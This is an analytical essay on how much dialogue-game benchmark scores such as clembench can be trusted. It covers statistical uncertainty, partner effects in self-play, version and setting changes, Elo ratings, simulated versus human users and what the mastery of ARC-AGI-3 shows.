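This calculation treats the two sets of grids as unrelated, but Chalamalasetti and colleagues gave every model the same instances. That allows a more precise comparison, because a confusing grid tends to hurt both models and so has little effect on the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across the grids, the standard error of the gap is:

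√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If the two models' results on the same grids had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 9.2 to about 6.5 points. Even the pattern most favourable to Claude, in which it won every grid that GPT-4 won and three more, would not establish that Claude is better. Only those three grids would distinguish the models, and two equally good models would split three such grids 3–0 in one direction or the other a quarter of the time. An unpaired comparison would need about 460 grids per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7.5 points.

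Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that they used small samples to save money and energy. Few leaderboards show how uncertain small samples make a score. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which covers a test of 30 programming tasks, does. In November 2026 it listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a pass rate of 40% and a range of 24% to 56%.

Averages over several games are more reliable. In 2023, GPT-4's average quality score was 19 points higher than GPT-3.5's, and the standard error of GPT-4's average was about two points. But that standard error covers only the variation from which instances of each game were used. A claim about language understanding extends beyond these seven games, so the games are a sample too. GPT-4 led in all seven, by 4 to 36 points, and treating the games as a random sample gives its average lead a standard error of about 4.5 points. The lead is still convincing,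 although three of the seven games are versions of Wordle and hardly count as separate evidence.

### Current scores

Hakimov and colleagues published these scores in August 2026:

| Model | Clemscore in English | Average over 30 languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 78.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 58.5 |
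| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 16.0 |

Each score comes from a single run, so GPT-5.4's higher score in English could be luck. But GPT-5.4 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 in all 30 languages, by between 1.1 points in Romanian and 17.4 in Chinese. Luck is not a plausible explanation for that, even though the 30 runs aren't fully independent because they use the same games.

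Third place is less certain. Nemotron leads GLM-5.2 by 2.6 points in English but trails it in 28 of the other 29 languages. Nemotron may be better in English, or its lead may be due to chance.

### When nothing has changed

Li measured the noise in clembench by accident. Li had put a small model through two further stages of training, but later discovered that software faults had left it unchanged. The three supposedly different models had scored 43.85, 44.09 and 43.35. Li ran them at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, and the transcripts were identical in 13 of the 14 games. In the other, an adventure game, the program didn't always process items in the same order, which moved the overall score by up to 0.74 points.

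Differences in hardware and software also add variation to scores. The organisers of the LM Playschool Challenge reported a clemscore of 13.05 for the untrained base model, while Li's *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports 11.91 for the same model in a local run. Li therefore compared versions of the model on the same machine when deciding which training steps to keep.

Reusing a small test set to choose between models can also inflate the chosen model's score. Li chose among many versions of the model by their scores on the same 67 episodes, which favours versions that happen to do well on them. The chosen version scored 48.70 on those episodes and 38.92 in the official evaluation, while the untrained model dropped only from 13.05 to 10.67. The two evaluations used different episodes, so part of the decline may have another cause.

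### Practice

The challenge also produced two scores that differ because of practice. One team trained a model with two billion parameters on dialogue games, and it scored 49.60 on the public games. A model from the same family with nine billion parameters, without this training, scored 31.91. On kinds of games that the organisers had kept secret, the larger model did better, scoring 24.91 to the smaller model's 14.56.

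Across the challenge's 11 submissions, the public score correlated at 0.93 with the score on new episodes of familiar kinds of games, but only at 0.30 with the score on unfamiliar kinds. A lead on the public games was therefore weak evidence of any broader advantage. People had trained the submitted models specifically for such games, so the correlation with scores on unfamiliar kinds may well be higher among general-purpose models. But companies rarely disclose enough about their training to show how much a model has practiced on such games.

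### The partner

In a two-player game, a self-play score belongs to a pair. Chalamalasetti and colleagues say that their measures can't usually separate the contributions of the two roles. They also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mixed pairs, which makes some separation possible. These are the results for the drawing game, with a last column that counts unfinished episodes as zero:

| Gives instructions | Follows them | Percentage played | Quality | Quality with unfinished as zero |
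|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 97.5 | 60.28 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 97.5 | 64.95 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 77.5 | 89.06 | 69.0 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raises quality by 5 to 8 points in the follower role and by 21 to 24 in the instructor role. Most of GPT-4's advantage in finished drawings therefore comes from giving better instructions, which can't be inferred from the self-play scores alone (60 for GPT-3.5 and 89 for GPT-4). GPT-4 also often writes several turns at once, which ends many episodes early. When those episodes count as zero, GPT-4 instructing GPT-3.5 scores lowest of the four pairs.

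In the reference game, the gains from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in each role don't add up to the gain from replacing it in both. GPT-3.5 scored 55 with itself, 57.5 when it described the grids to GPT-4, and 47.5 when GPT-4 described them to it. GPT-4 scored 75 with itself, so it seems to help only when it plays both roles. This may be because a model understands its own way of describing things particularly well, in which case self-play would overstate how well it communicates with anyone else. With 40 episodes per pair, though, this pattern could still be chance. The gain from using GPT-4 in both roles is 25 points larger than the sum of the gains from using it in each role alone, with a standard error of about 15.

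The remedy is to test models with the same partners. Pairing every model with every other in both roles would take many games, since 53 models make 2,809 ordered pairs including self-play. A small fixed panel of partners would require fewer games, and the developers could report a separate score for each role.

### Versions, prompts and settings

A new version of the benchmark can change the gap between two models even if neither model has changed. These releases, for example, played clembench before and after Beyer and colleagues revised it:

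| Model | November 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 release) | 60.90 | 51.09 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 release) | 60.33 | 51.99 |
| Claude 2.1 | 36.38 | 32.50 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 19.72 | 23.64 |
| Sheep-Duck-Llama-2-70B | 17.12 | 21.50 |

The two GPT-4 releases lost eight to ten points and swapped places, while two open models gained about four, so readers can't convert old scores into new ones by adding or subtracting a constant. The rank correlation between the versions is 0.71, which for 19 models means that about 25 of the 171 pairs changed order.

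clembench now exists in several versions. The transcripts behind *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* come from three of them, numbered 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0. Closed models can change as well, because companies may update the system behind a name without telling anyone. Schlangen and colleagues describe clembench's results as reproducible only as long as that doesn't happen.

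Within one version, every model gets the same prompts, which Chalamalasetti and colleagues say makes the comparison valid. This removes one kind of unfairness, but the same wording can suit one model better than another. The developers checked that GPT-3.5 seemed able to follow the prompts but did not check the others. The language of the prompt can even reverse which of two models scores higher, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in the Turkish and Telugu versions of the reference game.

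Results also depend on how long a model may reason before it answers. Li's evaluation switched off the model's separate reasoning mode. Hakimov and colleagues left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting and limited most replies to 500 tokens. These defaults differ between companies, so part of GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 could come from a default that allows more reasoning. Researchers would have to run both models at several reasoning settings and compare their scores at each to find out whether longer reasoning helps here, as it helped GPT-5 at chess.

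### Comparison with people

Beyer and colleagues averaged 86.93 when they played four games themselves, while the best model had a clemscore of 58.30, and they concluded that people were far ahead. But their 86.93 measures only average quality on those four games, whereas the model's clemscore also covers other games and drops with every unfinished episode. Schlangen and colleagues later made a fairer comparison with o3-mini, using average quality on the same four games for both people and the model, and found a gap of less than five points.

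The human average is uncertain because the players completed only 10 to 15 episodes of each game. They won every episode of the reference game, but someone who wins only 80% of the time would still have a small chance of winning 15 in a row. The players had also created the benchmark, so they knew the games well, although nobody played a game whose instances they had helped create. They described their results as expert performance, and people new to the games might do worse.

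Nobody has published a human score for the 14 games on which GPT-5.4 scored 91.8, so it is hard to tell how much higher a model could score. Even a perfect player sometimes needs a second guess in Taboo or Wordle, so the highest achievable score is below 100. As models approach that limit, the differences between their scores will depend increasingly on a few unusual instances and formatting errors. Two models with very different abilities could then have almost the same score.

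### Ratings from head-to-head play

Competitive games avoid this ceiling because the opponents improve along with the players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chess, poker and Werewolf from the Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform.

For chess they use a version of the Elo system, which gives each player a rating R so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

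P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings are expected to be evenly matched, and a model rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win about 91% of the time. The researchers found the ratings that best fitted all the results at once, counting a draw as half a win.

Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1297. With a 28-point lead, Pro would be expected to score 54% against Flash. Their 95% intervals, 1217–1428 and 1205–1405, overlap almost entirely. When the researchers started the games from 20 common openings instead, Flash scored ten points higher than Pro. OpenAI's o3 was about 300 points behind both models in each version, so its third place is much more certain than the order of the top two.

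Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. If they added a weaker model and set that to zero instead, every existing rating would rise even though the models played no better. An Elo point also doesn't represent the same amount of skill in every game. In Werewolf, the best of eight models led the worst by 151 points, which predicts winning about 70% of the time. In chess, the corresponding lead was 1325 points.

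The choice of opponents can matter even more than the zero point. For the poker results, the researchers ranked ten models by money won per hand. Grok 4 came third, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its success came from large wins in favourable matchups, including the one against GPT-5 mini, which it beat 90% of the time. With fewer weak opponents, it might have ranked lower. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash.

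Head-to-head results can also form cycles, in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If each model wins 70% of its matches against the one it usually beats, all three will get the same Elo rating, which predicts an even contest between each pair.

Small samples can also create cycles that aren't real. The researchers found no cycle among the eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles on average. Someone who had run only 1,000 games might have concluded that the models had incompatible styles of play.

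Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues took more care to control for luck than most benchmark developers. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, so both models got the same good and bad hands. This is the same idea as comparing Claude and GPT-4 grid by grid.

In Werewolf, a model's result also depends on its role and its teammates. The researchers therefore calculated how a team's chance of winning changed when one model replaced another in the same role. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team's chance in every role. clembench's developers could use a similar calculation to separate the describer's effect on the score from the guesser's.

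Precise ratings in one game don't necessarily carry over to another. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 ranked first. A reliable difference in rating may therefore reflect skill at only one game. Even in Werewolf, the only dialogue game of the three, a model can win through skill at deception.

### An index with intervals

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a general index and publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model's score. In one release, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (158.4–170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2–169.2). These intervals overlap too much for the order of the two models to be meaningful, and the order was reversed in a later release, in Epoch AI's *Models*, where Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162. GPT-4o's score of 129.3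 (127.0–133.3) is far below both.

Two models may still differ even if their intervals overlap. Some of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how hard the most difficult benchmarks are, may affect both models in the same way, and that part cancels when we compare them. An interval for the difference itself would be more useful. The published bounds also don't cover every kind of uncertainty. Epoch AI lists the same index value for GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, so we can't use the index to tell how much the setting matters.

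Epoch AI's index also ranks the two leading models on clembench in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 158.3 (154.6–165.9) and GPT-5.4 scores 156.2 (153.7–163.8), a difference well within the uncertainty. GPT-5.4's consistent lead on clembench is therefore unlikely to reflect only greater general ability. GPT-5.4 may be better at using language interactively, but longer default reasoning or more practice at similar games would also explain the lead. Running both models with equal reasoning budgets on kinds of games that neither has seen would help decide between these explanations.

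## From success in the game to language use outside it

Suppose GPT-5.4 outscores Claude Opus 4.8 because it is better at what the 14 games require. If we then expect it to be more help with assembling a wardrobe or rebooking a flight, we are assuming premise 6, that what holds in the game also holds for language use outside it. Researchers have argued about this step since the early 1970s, when SHRDLU, the program Haugeland criticised, could converse impressively about toy blocks but about nothing else.

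### SHRDLU and the toy world

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, described in 1972, controlled a simulated arm above a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. When a person told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one they meant. SHRDLU could work out what "it" referred to in a long command and answer questions about why it had moved a block. These conversations would count as a dialogue game under Schlangen's definition, and he grants that SHRDLU seemed to demonstrate situated language understanding quite well.

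In the same year, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert introduced the term "micro-world" for such settings. They thought that solving a problem often means learning one's way around the small world it exists in.

Haugeland argued in 1985 that the complications of everyday life that a small world leaves out are not like the friction physicists ignore when they study motion. A frictionless wheel is a good approximation of a real one because the differences are small and physicists know where they arise. SHRDLU's tasks never depended on why someone wanted a block moved, or whether a child would cry if the tower fell. If such things are most of what makes understanding hard, small corrections will not extend a theory of understanding in the blocks world to everyday life.

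The objection applies more to some clembench games than to others. The character grids in the drawing game contain even less than SHRDLU's table, but Taboo is more open because players can use anything they know about the target word. Winograd wrote SHRDLU for the blocks, so its success there was no evidence that it could handle other topics. Companies build models like GPT-5.4 for general use, so success in a small world is better evidence of how they handle other topics, unless they have been trained heavily on that world.

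### Removing restrictions one at a time

Schlangen answers with a plan to start with simple games and lift one restriction after another. In 2023 he thought the field was still near the bottom of his order of complexity. One of his examples was TEACh, in which one player types instructions and the other carries them out in a simulated home, such as fetching a potato or putting all the plates on the table. He considered it a relatively simple game, yet even the best models did only modestly well.

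Haugeland's comparison suggests how to check whether this strategy works. A physicist can add friction back into the calculation and predict how a real wheel will roll. Similarly, testers could measure how well several models play a reference game with fixed pictures and, separately, how well each model keeps up with a changing scene. They could then use both results to predict scores in a reference game with changing pictures. If the predictions also hold for new models, fixing the pictures was like ignoring friction, a simplification that can be corrected for later. If the models' ranking changes unpredictably whenever a designer removes a restriction, the simple game was a poor approximation of the harder one. After designers have removed the restrictions one by one, the final prediction has to be about a task outside any game.

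As far as published work shows, nobody has run this check on dialogue games. The nearest result is discouraging. In the LM Playschool Challenge, scores on the public games were a poor guide to scores on unfamiliar kinds of games, although those models had been trained specifically for the challenge.

Some restrictions can't be removed, because they are part of what makes an activity a game. The designer fixes the goal in advance, and a program must be able to tell whether the players reached it. Schlangen acknowledges that not all language use has a definite goal, but argues that conversations have a beginning and an end, so we can assume at least the broad goal of getting from one to the other. Conversations may have that goal, but it is too vague to score. For example, it is hard to see what a Game Master would check when one friend says "next time" and the other replies "drinks?"

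Schlangen also hopes that testing systems thoroughly in simple settings first will make it safer to develop ones that act in the physical world, though he says this argument needs more work. The argument also depends on premise 6, because good results in a simulated kitchen are evidence that a system will be safe in a real one only if they carry over.

### Tests for people and tests for programs

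Universities can rely on language exams with artificial tasks because, as Schlangen pointed out, human candidates already use language every day. A model's everyday competence, however, is in question, and the model may have been trained on material very similar to the test.

A made-up example shows how much this background matters. Suppose that 80% of test-takers with an everyday command of the language pass an exam, and 20% of those without it also pass. If b is the share of test-takers who have that command, the probability that someone who passes has it is:

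0.8b ÷ (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

If 99% of human candidates have command of the language, a pass raises the probability that a candidate has it to 99.7%, and a fail lowers it only to 96%. The examiner's confidence comes almost entirely from knowing that the candidate is a person who lives among speakers of the language. If only 20% of programs had that command, a pass would raise the probability for a program to 50%. Nobody knows what percentage of programs have it, or whether the pass rates would be the same for them.

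Pass marks set for people therefore don't carry over to models. A university can require a certain score because earlier students with that score mostly coped with lectures. To set a minimum clemscore for its booking assistant, a company would need similar records of how often models with different scores booked the wrong flight.

A model that beats the human average on clembench has not necessarily overtaken people at understanding language. Schlangen says that dialogue games would not be much use for testing people's understanding, because most people find situated conversation easy, except perhaps when they play in a foreign language. Differences in Taboo scores among adult native speakers may come from attention or practice at the game. The human scores still show that people can follow the instructions and solve the puzzles.

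### General claims and narrow ones

Raji, Denton and colleagues made a broader case against general benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. A dataset is likewise a limited collection, even if it has a general name like GLUE, the "General Language Understanding Evaluation".

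As Schlangen summarises their criticism, it is a mistake to measure understanding in the abstract, with tasks that have no value outside the test. Such tests also fail to separate language ability from recall of facts about the world, which are endless. He replies that the designer of a game can limit the knowledge it requires. His claim is also narrower, since his construct is situated language understanding rather than everything people do with language.

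The first part of the reply works for the drawing game, where players need to know little beyond rows, columns and letters. It works less well for Taboo, because players can't describe a word if they don't know what it means. Limiting knowledge also strengthens Haugeland's objection, because a game that requires almost no knowledge of the world is like the world of toy blocks again. Designers can't fully answer both critics with the same game, but they could use a bare game and a richer one and compare the results.

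The narrower claim is a better defence, but "situated language understanding" still covers activities as different as assembling furniture and comforting a friend. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that the tasks have no value outside the game. People play Taboo for fun, and nobody needs a model that plays it with itself. Raji and colleagues would presumably prefer a test of whether a model can rebook a flight, because that ability is useful whatever else the test measures.

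### Predicting how models do with real people

The most direct test of premise 6 would compare models' game scores with how well they help real people. No such study seems to have appeared for clembench. The closest evidence is the partial agreement between its scores and the votes on LM Arena, which Schlangen and colleagues themselves consider more ecologically valid than games. They have added software that lets a person take one of the roles in a game, so they could at least test whether self-play scores predict play with human partners. Schlangen recommends that such tests combine measures of success with questionnaires about the experience.

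More evidence exists on a related question, whether conversations with simulated users predict conversations with real ones. Self-play similarly puts a model in the place of a human partner. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings as scarce, but several have appeared since.

Two of them used τ-bench, in which one model works as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline and another plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded at 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and at 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

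They then chose 18 tasks covering six levels of difficulty and replaced the simulated customers with people. By design, GPT-4o's success rate on these tasks averaged 50% with simulated customers. The overall rate with Americans was close, at 45.2%, but the gap at individual levels averaged 15 points. GPT-4o had failed every simulated run of the hardest tasks, yet it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, because GPT-4o failed all five simulated runs of some of them by chance.

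The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. GPT-4o succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%. A single score from self-play can't show these differences.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

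Differences in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use and also found that the simulations didn't reproduce the friction real users bring. Tests that rely on simulated users may therefore overestimate how well agents perform.

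These results matter for clembench because asking for missing information and repairing misunderstandings are central to conversational grounding. A partner that explains everything clearly leaves little to repair, and self-play may leave even less, since the partner is the same model. Asking simulated users to behave more like people doesn't reliably solve this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5 mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

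Their study also shows how hard it is to choose a criterion for validating a game. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. People judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, compared with about 67% of the officially successful ones, so the official result barely predicted their judgments. But customers can't see the database, and some may have believed an agent that wrongly told them everything was done. Neither measure would be a safe criterion alone.

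### Rankings hold up better than success rates

Someone choosing between models needs an accurate ranking more than accurate success rates. If simulated customers raise every model's success rate by ten points, the best model still ranks first. Zhou and colleagues mainly tested a single agent, so their results don't establish whether simulation changes the ranking.

*EIBench* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It ranks models by how well they handle a simulated person's emotions. When human annotators talked to the models and chose the better one, their ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and at 0.70 with another's. A few models moved several places, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse with people. Each simulator also favoured its own model, so testers should be careful when the same model is both player and partner.

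*InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports the strongest positive result. It tested AI interviewers on both simulated interviewees and people, and the two sets of results correlated at between 0.74 and 1 on 10 of 12 measures. A correlation of 1 is suspiciously high for human data and suggests the comparison had few data points. But an interview is a real conversational task, and someone could have used the simulation to pick the better interviewer.

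Seeming human is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simulator to be useful for ranking. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared simulated users of search engines. Two of them scored almost the same on a common test of human-likeness (0.910 and 0.919), but the Kendall's tau between their rankings of search systems and a trusted ranking was 0.82 for one and 0.07 for the other. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) recommends checking directly whether simulated conversations support reliable comparisons between agents. For dialogue games, whether self-play looks like human play would matter less than whether it ranks models in the same order as human play does.

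Model rankings can also change with the interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared results from the programming interfaces that researchers use with those from the chatbots that the public uses. Across nine question sets, the two rankings correlated at 0.52 on average, ranging from 0.07 for the maths problems in GSM8K to 0.96 for TruthfulQA. The low correlations may partly reflect tests that are too easy to separate current models. Still, a ranking that changes between two interfaces to the same product is a weak basis for predicting how models will perform in other kinds of conversation.

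As a practical compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many models, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones, to see whether the ranking stays the same. clembench's developers could do this with a few models from different parts of the table and a task such as planning a trip.

### What happened when models mastered ARC-AGI-3

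No dialogue game has yet shown what happens once models reach the top of the scale, but a game-based test of learning has. In March, ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that runs benchmarks and competitions, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. The games involve no conversation, and the designers deliberately left out cultural knowledge.

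ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation set a human baseline by inviting members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and giving them one attempt at each unfamiliar game. The leading models scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch. According to The Decoder, the makers took these scores as a sign of how far AI systems were from human-like adaptability. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the games' requirements, including planning and adapting to novelty, are "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents".

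By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, had already reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It also repeated its statement from the benchmark's launch that reaching the ceiling would not be "proof of achieving AGI", which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It now describes the benchmark's scope as "tightly bounded" and says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

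A game can require some, but not all, of the abilities that real tasks require, so failure can be informative even if success proves little. But early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were less informative than they seemed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its earlier low score understated its ability in the games and was a poor guide to its ability elsewhere.

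The set-up still affects the scores of top models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score depended on an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

The foundation's results also allow a rough version of the check that Haugeland's objection requires. ARC-AGI-2, the previous test, uses fixed visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 removes that restriction by making the player explore. Among the listed models with scores on both tests, all those below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Models with roughly 90% on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 7.78% (GPT-5.6) to 97.46% (Gemini 4 Argon) on ARC-AGI-3, though differences in set-up explain some of that range. Scores on the simpler test therefore predicted failure on the harder one quite well but predicted success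 poorly.
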